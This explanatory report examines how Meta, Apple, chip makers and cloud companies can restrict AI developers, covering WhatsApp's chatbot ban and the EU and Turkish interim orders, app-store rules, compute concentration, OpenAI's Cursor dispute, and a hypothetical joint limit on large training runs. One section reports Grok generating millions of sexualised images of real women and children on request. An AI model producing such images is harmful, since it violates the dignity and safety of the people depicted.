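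An airline can therefore keep a customer-service bot built on OpenAI's model, but OpenAI can't offer ChatGPT itself on WhatsApp. It is less clear whether the rule bars bots that fall in between. PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service bot that also answers general-knowledge questions.

The ban applied immediately to AI companies that had not yet launched on WhatsApp, and from 15 January 2026 to those already there. Neither users nor developers had a setting to change this default limit. Meta could enforce it without reading anyone's messages, because a public chatbot has to advertise its phone number.

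Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, did not need an exemption from the terms because it is built into WhatsApp and does not depend on the business connection. According to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*, people in Türkiye could open it from an icon, the search bar or a group chat, and could not remove the icon. The terms left Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp in most countries, although they appeared to treat all AI companies alike.

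Meta said that chatbots had greatly increased the number of messages and required a kind of support it was not ready to provide. This may be partly true, since Meta had designed the connection for customer service. But a limit on messages per account, or a charge for each message, would have reduced the load without banning anyone. The Turkish authority also found that Meta had earlier encouraged AI companies to build chatbots for WhatsApp and given some of them technical help.

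Meta also had a commercial motive. It charges businesses for several kinds of message but had no price for chatbot replies. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told investors that business messaging should be "the next pillar of our business". Excluding rivals protected Meta AI from competition and left room for the AI agent that Meta began offering to businesses in June 2026.

The terms also bar businesses from letting anyone use data from their WhatsApp conversations to train AI, except to fine-tune a model for the business's own use. This keeps one source of text from other developers but does not restrict their training on other data.

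### From a ban to a fee to free access

Italy's competition authority acted first. It was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp, and on 25 November 2025 it added the new business terms to the case, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. In December it ordered Meta to suspend the ban while the investigation continued. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, opened an inquiry in January and issued a similar order. A court reportedly suspended that order later that month, and CADE's tribunal restored it in early March. When the ban took effect on 15 January, Meta exempted users with Italian or Brazilian phone numbers.

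The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, had opened its own investigation on 4 December. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* ranks it only third for speed. On 9 February, the Commission announced in *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026) that it had sent Meta a statement of objections, which sets out the case against a company so that it can reply. The statement covered the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) except Italy, where the national authority had already acted.

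Meta replied on 2 March and changed its policy two days later. It would readmit AI companies in the EEA but charge them for each message, as it had done in Italy since 16 February. TechCrunch reported prices of about 5 to 13 euro cents, depending on the country. Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten questions a day and gets one message in reply to each. The developer would owe Meta, for a month:

300 × €0.05 = €15, or 300 × €0.13 = €39

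Most people pay nothing for a chatbot, and a popular subscription costs about €20 a month. Long answers would cost more because Meta charged per message, not per question.

In April the Commission extended its case to Italy and told Meta that the fee appeared to have the same effect as the ban (European Commission, *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*, 2026). Meta stopped charging the fee in the EEA on 13 May, before the Commission had ordered it to.

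On 9 June, the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access to WhatsApp (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Ribera (2026), the EU's competition commissioner, says in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the order lasts until the Commission decides the case, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. ChatGPT was back on WhatsApp by July, according to t3n's *ChatGPT zurück auf Whatsapp* (2026).

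Türkiye's competition authority decided on 14 May to open its own investigation and announced it on 5 June, together with an interim order. The order requires Meta to allow general-purpose chatbots on WhatsApp without creating practical or economic obstacles, according to *Turkish competition body launches probe, interim measure against Meta over AI practices* (Avcioglu, 2026).

Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), which the company updated on 15 October, gives the position by country:

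| Users with phone numbers from | Access for rival chatbots | Meta's fee for their replies |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Exempt from the ban when it took effect | Charged from 16 February to 12 May 2026, free since |
| The other 29 EEA countries | Restored on 11 March 2026 | Charged from 11 March to 12 May 2026, free since |
| Brazil | Exempt from the ban when it took effect | Charged since 11 March 2026 |
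| Türkiye | Restored on 15 October 2026 | Free |
| All other countries | Banned | Not applicable |

Meta allows general-purpose chatbots on WhatsApp only where the law requires it, and a regulator can overrule Meta only for users in its own territory. The ban therefore still applies in India and the United States. A company can offer its chatbot to someone with a German number but not to someone with an American one.

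### The legal test for an interim order

Antitrust investigations are slow. Kirkwood cites a study that found the Commission took almost four years on average to establish whether a company had broken the law. The Commission opened its case against Google's shopping service in 2010 and reached a decision in 2017, and the court appeals ended only in 2024. A start-up could go out of business long before it won such a case.

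Article 8(1) of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission act earlier if it can show an infringement "at first sight" and urgency due to the risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The "at first sight" test is a lower standard of proof than a final decision requires. A competitor's lost revenue would not be enough on its own to show such harm. The Commission had used this power only once before, against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019.

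The Commission had to find that Meta was dominant before it could show an infringement. It concluded that Meta, through WhatsApp, had probably been dominant in consumer messaging apps in the EEA since at least January 2023. It then treated the ban as a refusal to deal, which is a company's decision not to supply a customer or rival.

European courts usually require a dominant company to share something only if rivals cannot compete without it. ChatGPT would have failed that test, because it could compete through its own app and website. But Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Steptoe, explains that the threshold is lower when a company withdraws access it has already given. In 2025, the EU's highest court also ruled against Google for keeping a car-charging app off Android Auto, its software for car screens. Rivals did not have to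 show that they needed Android Auto to survive, because Google had built it "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use it".

The Commission saw the matter as urgent because the AI market was moving quickly. It feared that smaller assistants would lose their chance to grow while users got used to Meta AI, and that a victory years later would not bring those users back.

Meta replied that the business connection was not an important way for chatbots to reach users. That is fairly convincing for OpenAI. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so the 50 million on WhatsApp were equivalent to about 6% of them. A start-up whose assistant works mainly through messaging apps has much more to lose. The order helps both because the Commission was protecting the market, not only its weakest competitors. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU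 Commission* reports that the full decision, published on 20 October, rejected Meta's arguments about access, technical load and fees.

Meta said it would appeal, and complained that the Commission had let "some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, as The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026) reports. This argument was weak in June, when Meta did not charge ordinary businesses for replies to customers either. It became stronger on 1 October, when Meta resumed charging European businesses for those replies while OpenAI still paid nothing to answer ChatGPT users on WhatsApp.

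Meta's position would have been safer if it had never let chatbots onto WhatsApp, rather than admitting them and later withdrawing access. The owner of a new platform therefore has a reason to admit outsiders cautiously or not at all.

The order restores the earlier terms, which already contained general rules for businesses, so it does not prevent Meta from removing a chatbot for misconduct. Meta could presumably still cut off an AI company for sending spam or defrauding users, if it enforced those rules against others too.

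### How Apple blocks an app

Apple has more direct control over the iPhone, because the phone's operating system runs an app only if it has a valid digital signature. Developers sign their apps with a certificate from Apple and submit them for review. Apple's staff and automated tools check each app against the company's guidelines. If the app passes, Apple signs it and adds it to the App Store. Developers can install unreviewed apps on a limited number of phones for testing, but they cannot reach the public that way.

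In 2024 Apple reviewed about 7.8 million submissions and rejected about a quarter of them, or 1.9 million. Many of these were repeat attempts, since a developer can fix a problem and resubmit. Developers can also appeal to a board within Apple.

Removing an app from the store stops new downloads and updates but leaves the app on phones that already have it. Apple can also stop installed apps from working by revoking a certificate. In January 2019 it revoked Facebook's certificate for employees' apps after Facebook used it to give the public an app that collected their data. The revocation stopped Facebook's internal apps from working on its employees' iPhones.

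Apple's control is weaker in the EU, where the Digital Markets Act has allowed other app stores on iPhones since March 2024. Apple still checks and signs the apps in these stores, mainly for security and fraud, but can't apply all its content rules. In February 2025 one of these stores began offering a pornography app that Apple would not have accepted in its own store. Google's control of Android is even weaker, since most Android phones can install apps from outside its store.

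### Apple's rules for AI

Since November 2025, Apple's guideline on data sharing has specifically mentioned AI. An app must disclose where it will share personal data with other companies, "including with third-party AI", and get the user's explicit permission first. Sharing is therefore off by default, and each user decides whether to allow it.

Apple's reviewers can check whether an app asks for permission, but they can't fully trace where its data goes. A diary app might send its entries to the developer's own server, which could then forward them to an AI company. Apple can see only the first transfer, so it relies on the developer to be honest about the second.

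An older rule, guideline 2.5.2, affects apps that generate code. An app may not download or run code that "introduces or changes features or functionality of the app". Without this rule, a developer could get a calculator approved and then turn it into a gambling app. Educational apps have a narrow exception if users can see and edit all the code.

This rule is awkward for a new kind of app, in which a user describes a program in ordinary words and an AI model writes it. Running that program inside the app closely resembles adding a feature Apple hasn't reviewed. In March 2026, The Information reported that Apple was holding up updates to two such apps, Replit and Vibecode. Apple reportedly wanted Replit to open generated programs in a web browser, and Vibecode to stop generating software for Apple devices.

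The rule sensibly guards against users running harmful programs that nobody has checked. But Apple also had an interest in enforcing it, because these apps could help people avoid the commission it takes on many sales in its store, and because it had just added AI agents to Xcode, its own programming tool for the Mac. Apple probably did not design the rule against these apps, since it wrote the rule long before they existed, but it did choose when to start enforcing it strictly.

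The data rule and the code rule both concern what an app does on the phone, but most chatbots run on the developer's servers. Apple reviews the app's interface, and the developer can replace the model or add a feature the next day without submitting a new version.

### What happened when Grok undressed people

Much can change after an app is approved, as it did with Grok. In late December 2025, people on the social network X, which xAI then owned, began asking Grok to edit photographs of women and children to show them in bikinis or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of the images Grok posted on X over 11 days and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

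Both app stores had rules against this. Apple bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and requires apps that publish users' content to filter out objectionable material. Google prohibits apps that claim to undress people and holds developers responsible for what their AI generates. On 9 January, three US senators asked the two companies to remove X and Grok until xAI fixed the problem. Neither company removed them, and neither publicly explained why.

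Apple had in fact been negotiating. In April NBC News obtained a letter in which Apple told the senators that it had found both X and Grok in breach of its guidelines and asked for plans to improve their moderation. After reviewing new versions, it decided that the problem was largely solved in X but not in Grok. Apple rejected the Grok update and warned that it could remove the app. It approved a later version after xAI made further changes. It is not publicly known whether Google made a similar threat.

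It is hard to judge how much Apple's threat achieved. On 9 January X limited some of Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, and a few days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California were investigating. Any of these actions could have persuaded xAI to make the changes. In February Reuters reporters could still get Grok to produce sexualised pictures of people, even when they told it that those people had not consented.

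### Large and small developers

Small developers fared worse once someone complained about them. In late January the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, said it had found 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could undress people in photographs. Apple removed 28 of them within days, and Google suspended several. The developers may have received private warnings, but most were off Apple's store before the public learned their names. Grok stayed available throughout, even after Apple concluded that it was breaking the rules.

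This comparison supports the complaint that Apple is more lenient with large developers, but Grok also had more uses than many of the smaller apps. Those apps existed mainly to undress people in photos, so removing them deprived users of little else. Grok also answers questions and writes text, and removing X would have cut many people off from news and conversation. A fair test would compare Grok with a small general-purpose chatbot that had produced similar images, but no such case is known.

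Apple has removed well-known apps before. In November 2018 it took down the blogging service Tumblr after child sexual abuse images got past the company's filters, and Tumblr returned about a month later. In August 2020 Apple and Google removed Fortnite within hours of its maker adding a payment option that avoided their commission. Fortnite's breach was deliberate, easy to prove and expensive for the stores, while Grok's was harder to measure and cost Apple nothing directly.

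Removing Grok would also have been riskier for Apple than removing a small developer's app. Musk's companies had sued Apple in August 2025, claiming that it favoured ChatGPT in the App Store, and they could have presented a removal as more evidence. Apple has not said whether the lawsuit influenced its decision.

Apple and Google had approved the smaller apps too, and did not strictly enforce their rules until outsiders drew attention to the apps. According to the Tech Transparency Project, the apps in the two stores had been downloaded more than 700 million times in total, though that includes apps with many other uses. The rules did not reliably restrict large or small developers by default. After the publicity, the stores gave a large developer time to correct its product but mostly removed small developers' apps before they were corrected.

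### Small models on phones and large ones in data centres

Apple also controls some models directly. Since September 2025, apps have been able to use a language model of about 3 billion parameters built into recent iPhones. Apple trains the model, filters its answers and sets the terms for using it. Developers can train an add-on, called an adapter, to specialise the model for a task, but they need Apple's permission to release the adapter in an app.

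Developers can put other models in their apps too. If each parameter takes half a byte after compression, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, the size in the European Commission's example, occupies:

3.8 billion × 0.5 bytes = 1.9 gigabytes

The iPhones Apple introduced in 2025 have 8 or 12 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for this. Apple could keep a particular model off most iPhones by rejecting every app that contains it.

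Training the same model needs much more memory, because the chip must also store corrections and running averages for each parameter. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 61 gigabytes in total. Time is an even bigger obstacle. An iPhone's graphics processor can perform roughly 2 trillion operations a second, so even without the memory limit it would need:

7.5 × 10²² ÷ (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.75 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 1,200 years

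A million phones could in theory do the arithmetic in less than half a day, but mobile connections are far too slow for the constant exchange of corrections, and phones overheat or run out of battery. Apple could also block this kind of training. Its guidelines already forbid apps from running unrelated work in the background and give cryptocurrency mining as an example.

Developers train large models on servers that Apple doesn't make or supply software for. Those servers don't check software for Apple's signature, and Apple cannot see what is running on them. If Apple banned a model from the iPhone, the developer could still finish training it, offer it on a website that iPhone owners can open in a browser, and sell access to other businesses.

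A ban by Apple could still reduce the money available for the next training run, particularly for a start-up that depends on its app. But it would do so by cutting the developer's income, months or years after the app's current model was trained.

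## How concentrated supply affects the choice to restrict

A chip maker or cloud company can harm a developer more by refusing to supply it than an app store can by refusing its app, especially if few others sell the same thing. But a supplier in a concentrated market often depends on a few large customers, owns shares in some of them, or sells AI models that compete with theirs. These interests affect whether the supplier restricts anyone, and whom.

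### Shares of chips, clouds and data centres

Nvidia accounted for about 65.5% of the AI computing power that the main chip designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google had about 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and Huawei 3%. Computing power is measured here in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers divided by that of an Nvidia H100.

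The research institute Epoch AI uses the same unit. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, most of its estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon.

Nvidia's position was stronger than 65.5% suggests, because Google and Amazon used their chips in their own data centres. Without those two, Nvidia's share was:

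2.96 million ÷ (2.96 million + 226,000 + 132,000) ≈ 89%

That has begun to change. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that Google now sells systems built on its TPU chips to other data-centre operators, and that these sales contributed meaningfully to its cloud growth.

Cloud services are less concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS had 26% of a $168 billion market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to figures from the market research firm Synergy reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Alibaba and Oracle had 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and Anthropic and the neocloud CoreWeave 2% each. Synergy counts revenue from rented computers, software platforms that run on them, and private clouds that a provider hosts for a customer. AI services make up about a third of the total, so shares of AI computing may differ considerably. Anthropic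 is on the list because it sells access to its models, although it rents most of the computers they run on.

Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. US guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The chip shares give:

65.6² + 21.6² + 5.0² + 4.9² + 2.9² ≈ 4,800

The cloud companies' market shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, of only about 1,350. A court might define the markets differently, but a developer clearly has more cloud companies than chip makers to choose from.

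The best figures on concentration in data centres measure who owns the chips inside them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate does not cover every owner.

### Suppliers, shareholders and rivals

Most leading developers depend on a company that also competes with them or partly owns them. The table combines estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with the supply relationships described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

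| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google's own data centres |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rents from Amazon and Google, and from SpaceX since May 2026 |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | Meta's own data centres; Meta also rents from Google and CoreWeave |
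| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | Mostly its own data centres |

These are middle estimates, and the ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first.

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and court documents showed that Google owned about 14% of the company in early 2025. Anthropic rents computing power from Google, whose models compete with Claude, and from SpaceX, another competitor. If Google stopped supplying Anthropic, it would lose the rent Anthropic pays and reduce the value of its stake, but it might win some of Anthropic's customers.

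Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. It rents computers to OpenAI and sells OpenAI's models to its cloud customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue from those sales, but has received none since the companies renegotiated in April 2026. Microsoft therefore has a strong reason to keep OpenAI's models available, even though it competes with OpenAI to sell them.

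Nvidia invests in the companies that use its chips. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic in turn promised to buy $30 billion of Nvidia-powered computing from Microsoft. Nvidia also owns shares in OpenAI and CoreWeave. If Nvidia stopped supplying any of these companies, it would damage its own investment.

In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download models and data, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia promised to leave the site open, according to The Next Web. The purchase gives Nvidia influence over how models are distributed, which it largely lacked as a chip maker. It could remove a model from the site or set conditions for downloading it. Nvidia also publishes its own models, so it would have a reason to display them more prominently.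 But anyone who has downloaded a model can usually post a copy elsewhere, so owning the site gives Nvidia less power over developers than controlling scarce chips does.

### Replacing a lost 300-megawatt site

A refusal does most harm when other suppliers have nothing to sell. Suppose a developer loses a 300-megawatt data centre, the size of Colossus 1. OpenAI's growth gives an idea of how long it would take to replace. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, an increase of 1,300 megawatts in 12 months. At that rate, replacing the site would take:

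300 ÷ (1,300 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.8 months

In 2024 OpenAI added only 400 megawatts of capacity. A developer growing at that pace would need nine months to replace the site. With 90 days' notice, it would be short of capacity for six months, while the faster developer could just about replace the site before losing it. Even the faster developer would use a whole quarter's growth to stay the same size.

Both estimates are optimistic, because OpenAI had arranged much of that capacity in advance. A developer that starts looking only after receiving notice may find that other customers have already reserved the next chips. IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers use the capacity almost as fast as it is added. At that rate, roughly 6,200 chips a day, Amazon would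 need about five weeks to match the 220,000 chips in Colossus 1 even if it gave every new chip to one developer, and its chips might be less powerful.

Building a replacement would probably take longer. xAI says it took 122 days to get the first 100,000 GPUs of Colossus 1 running in an existing factory building and another 92 days to double that number, about seven months in total. The industry regarded this as exceptionally fast.

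Google's order book suggests that the shortage will last. *Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet Cloud Comparison* (Qian, 2026) puts Google Cloud's backlog, meaning business contracted but not yet delivered, at about $560.8 billion. Google expects to deliver more than 55% of it within two years, or about $39 billion a quarter on average, compared with revenue of $30.7 billion in the latest quarter. Google has also been buying more computing power from other companies to meet demand.

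The effect of losing a site also depends on the developer's size. At the ratio of computing power to electricity that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, 300 megawatts supports about 275,000 H100-equivalents, which was about 16% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025 and 23% of what Anthropic used. A start-up with a single site would lose all its computing power.

### Dependence on large customers

A supplier may hesitate to enforce its rules if a few customers provide much of its income. Epoch AI notes that, according to Nvidia's disclosures up to January 2026, four or five customers provided about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, an average of 10% to 12.5% each. Removing many small Asian buyers from its approved list would cost Nvidia less than losing one of these customers.

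Nvidia's location-software requirement follows that pattern by exempting hyperscalers. Nvidia may have had other reasons to exempt them, since they are easier to find and have more to lose from smuggling than a new company in Malaysia. But revenue alone would have given Nvidia good reason to be cautious about restricting them.

A shortage reduces this dependence because another buyer will take the chips. SpaceX therefore expected that it could replace even a tenant as large as Anthropic. Nvidia's large customers could also retaliate in a way that SpaceX's tenants cannot. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and they would have a reason to make more if Nvidia refused to sell to them.

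### When refusing a rival pays

A supplier with its own model can gain customers by weakening a competitor. Economists compare that gain with the lost sales, a calculation sometimes called vertical arithmetic. Suppose a cloud company makes $1 billion a year from renting chips to a rival developer, and the rival's customers would be worth $6 billion a year in profit to whichever company served them. If a refusal costs the rival a third of its customers, and a quarter of those switch to the cloud company's model, the cloud company gains:

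$6 billion × 1/3 × 1/4 = $0.5 billion

If a cloud provider would gain $0.5 billion by refusing a tenant but lose $1 billion in rent, refusing loses money. In a shortage, another tenant would pay about the same for the chips, so the provider would lose almost no rent and nearly all of the $0.5 billion would be profit.

A cloud provider that sells its own AI models gains more from restricting a rival developer's computing power when supply is concentrated. With fewer other clouds, the rival would lose more of its customers, and with fewer competing models, more of those customers would switch to the provider's. The provider gains less if it owns shares in the rival, because it bears part of the damage.

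The revenue at stake may help explain why Google and SpaceX rent chips to Anthropic while Meta tried to keep rival chatbots off WhatsApp. Google and SpaceX earn billions of dollars from renting out chips, but Meta had no price for chatbot replies, so it gave up little revenue by excluding rivals.

### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI faced this choice as a supplier of models when a rival bought one of its customers. Cursor, a program for writing software with AI, had offered OpenAI's models for nearly four years. On 14 August 2026, SpaceX, which makes the competing model Grok, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract on 12 November and would not supply Cursor with future models in the meantime.

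OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives distrust of Elon Musk's companies as the reason for the decision. OpenAI said Twitter had broken its contract after Musk bought the company. It also said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, or training one model on another's answers. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rules.

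OpenAI could cancel the contract only for a limited time after Cursor changed owners, so it could not wait to see how SpaceX behaved. It also had to consider its upcoming model, Astra, and said that more capable AI gave it greater responsibility for how customers used its technology. This concern was reasonable, but the cut-off would also have made a competitor's new product less attractive.

OpenAI's cutoff of Cursor would have been an incomplete safeguard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, explains that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by opening their own OpenAI accounts and paying standard prices. SpaceX's software would presumably still have handled the models' answers, so the risk of distillation would have remained.

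On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI set no new deadline. On 2 December, the two companies announced a new agreement covering OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. By then, SpaceX had renamed the program Grok Build. OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections for its models and their outputs but did not describe them. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

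OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies but did not explain its change of mind in detail. Clubic relays two unconfirmed guesses by TechCrunch, that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI. OpenAI may also have given notice mainly to preserve its right to leave while it negotiated. Neither Cursor nor OpenAI could easily dictate terms to the other, because Cursor offered other developers' models and OpenAI could reach programmers through its own tools.

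### Developers with their own chips

Google is the hardest developer for a supplier to restrict. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that Google holds about a quarter of all AI computing power sold since 2022, and that its own TPUs provide around three-quarters of its share. If Nvidia refused to sell to Google, most of Google's computing power would be unaffected. Google still relies on companies further back in the supply chain to help design and manufacture its chips.

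Meta and SpaceX own data centres, so no cloud company could stop them from training a model. They fill those data centres mostly with Nvidia chips, so Nvidia could slow their expansion by withholding new chips, but it could not easily reclaim the ones they already own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so they are the leading American developers most exposed to a cloud company's decision. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, which gives it some protection. Both companies are reportedly interested in investing in their own computing power, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

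A cloud provider's rules for customers do not apply to its own AI lab, so a strict limit on customers' training could help that lab by leaving it with fewer competitors.

### Practical oversight or private power

Sastry and colleagues give the concentration of chip production as one reason that compute is practical to govern. A similar argument can be made for data centres. Five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI computing power, so an inspector could cover that share by checking their records. All five are large, established companies that cannot easily hide. All except Meta rent out computing power and already keep billing records for it.

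The remaining 29%, owned by companies other than the five hyperscalers, is still a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational supply at the end of 2025. If that was 1.74 million H100-equivalents, the world had roughly 12 to 17 million, and these other companies owned about 3.4 to 5 million, two to three times what OpenAI used. Much of it was already in use, and some belonged to Chinese companies, but a developer that the hyperscalers turned away might still find somewhere else to train.

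Critics of concentrated supply worry about who decides what to restrict. According to analysts cited in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), the concentration of computing power in a few companies could determine the pace of AI's development. A customer refused by one of many suppliers can go to another, and the refusal has little effect on anyone else. When only a few companies can supply enough chips, their judgement about which projects are acceptable starts to work like a public rule, although nobody outside the companies voted for it. In the Cursor dispute, a small-scale example of this problem, OpenAI publicly accused SpaceX's businesses of breaking contracts, then settled on terms that outsiders cannot examine.

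Concentrated supply is a better argument for inspecting suppliers than for letting them decide whom to refuse. Google owns shares in Anthropic and sells competing models, and its managers cannot easily set those interests aside when they decide whether to supply a rival. An inspector can examine Google's data centres without having either interest.

The number of suppliers may also change. The top three cloud companies had a combined share of 62% in the third quarter of 2025 and 61% a year later, while neoclouds grew quickly. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation. Consolidation would give inspectors fewer companies to check, but it would also leave developers with fewer alternatives if a supplier refused them.

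## Whether suppliers could jointly limit the largest training runs

A developer refused by one supplier can usually try another, but would have few alternatives if the largest suppliers all refused the same projects. Suppose Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia agreed by default not to support any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP unless an independent reviewer had judged it acceptably safe. The three cloud companies would not rent out chips for a run without this approval, and Nvidia would stop supplying chips and software to any company that carried out or hosted one.

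A joint limit is hypothetical, but suppliers already restrict access to chips individually. Nvidia reportedly considers who rents from a neocloud when deciding whether to supply it, and cloud companies cap the number of chips an account can use.

### Which developers the limit would reach

In September 2024, when Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, discussed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, he described it as the size of the largest runs so far. The leading developers now have enough chips to reach it quickly. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed would need:

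10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 2.93 million days

A developer could do the work in three days with a million such chips, or in about a month with 100,000. The table makes the same calculation for each developer, using Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power each used at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP with a tenth of its chips | Effect of the joint refusal |
|---|---|---|
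| OpenAI | 17 | Could not use Microsoft's chips for the run, but could try Oracle or CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 19 | None, unless Google applied the rule to itself |
| Anthropic | 25 | Could not use Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's chips for the run, but could try SpaceX |
| Meta | 29 | Would keep its own chips, but might get no more from Nvidia |
| SpaceX | 47 | Would keep its own chips, but might get no more from Nvidia |

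The limit would mainly restrict OpenAI and Anthropic, which used just under half of the five developers' combined computing power. Meta and SpaceX could finish an unreviewed run before a halt in deliveries did them much harm.

Nvidia's participation would matter most for the neoclouds. At the same 40% utilization, about 32,500 H100s can reach the threshold in 90 days, and the largest companies outside the agreement have more than that. Nvidia could warn them that they would lose access to future chips if they hosted an unreviewed run, much as it reportedly warned companies about hosting Chinese tenants.

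### Measuring and reviewing a run

Cloud providers could count chip-hours, as Egan and Heim proposed, but would face the same difficulties with reinforcement learning and split runs. Acting together would help with split runs, because the companies could compare their totals for each customer. But Google would then learn how much computing power its rival Anthropic was using at Amazon. To avoid this, an outside body could collect the figures and tell the suppliers only when a customer had crossed the threshold. Nvidia can't count a run's FLOP from its sales records, so it would depend on what data-centre operators reported.

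The suppliers would also have to keep revising the threshold as algorithms improved. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel adjust the threshold when a model matches earlier performance with less computing power, which would tend to lower the threshold. Belfield says it should instead rise so that it covers only a few leading systems. If the suppliers set the threshold themselves, three companies that sell their own models would decide how large a rival's training run could be, and each revision would be a new agreement among competitors.

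A reviewer cannot test a model that does not exist yet. Belfield suggests that developers submit a structured argument that the planned run is acceptably safe, as nuclear power plant operators do for their plants. The argument would cover the model's expected capabilities, how its parameters would be protected against theft, and the tests planned during training.

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose a scheme in which evaluators test the models themselves for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons. If a model has one, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models once notified. Researchers then study the capability and add safeguards, and work resumes when the models meet defined safety thresholds.

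The suppliers could combine the two methods by approving a plan in advance and suspending the machines if a later test went badly. But they would need the reviewer to interpret the tests, and Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that tests for known dangers can miss unexpected ones.

### Contracts already signed

Developers reserve computing power years ahead. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, and OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts. The full contracts are not public, so it is unclear how much freedom suppliers have to add a safety review.

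AWS could add a limit on training runs to its standard terms at will, but a developer spending billions of dollars has probably negotiated some protection against such changes. Commercial contracts often excuse a supplier if a new law forbids delivery, but a voluntary agreement among suppliers is not a law. A cloud company that blocked a run its contract allowed would therefore probably owe damages. If Nvidia had pressed the cloud company to break the contract, the developer might be able to sue Nvidia as well.

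The suppliers could avoid this by applying the limit only to new contracts, as Nvidia reportedly did with its 51% rule. The limit would then take effect slowly. Google expects to deliver just over 55% of its $560.8 billion cloud backlog within two years, which leaves up to:

$560.8 billion × 0.45 ≈ $252 billion

That much business could still be on the old terms after two years, although only part of the backlog is for training AI models.

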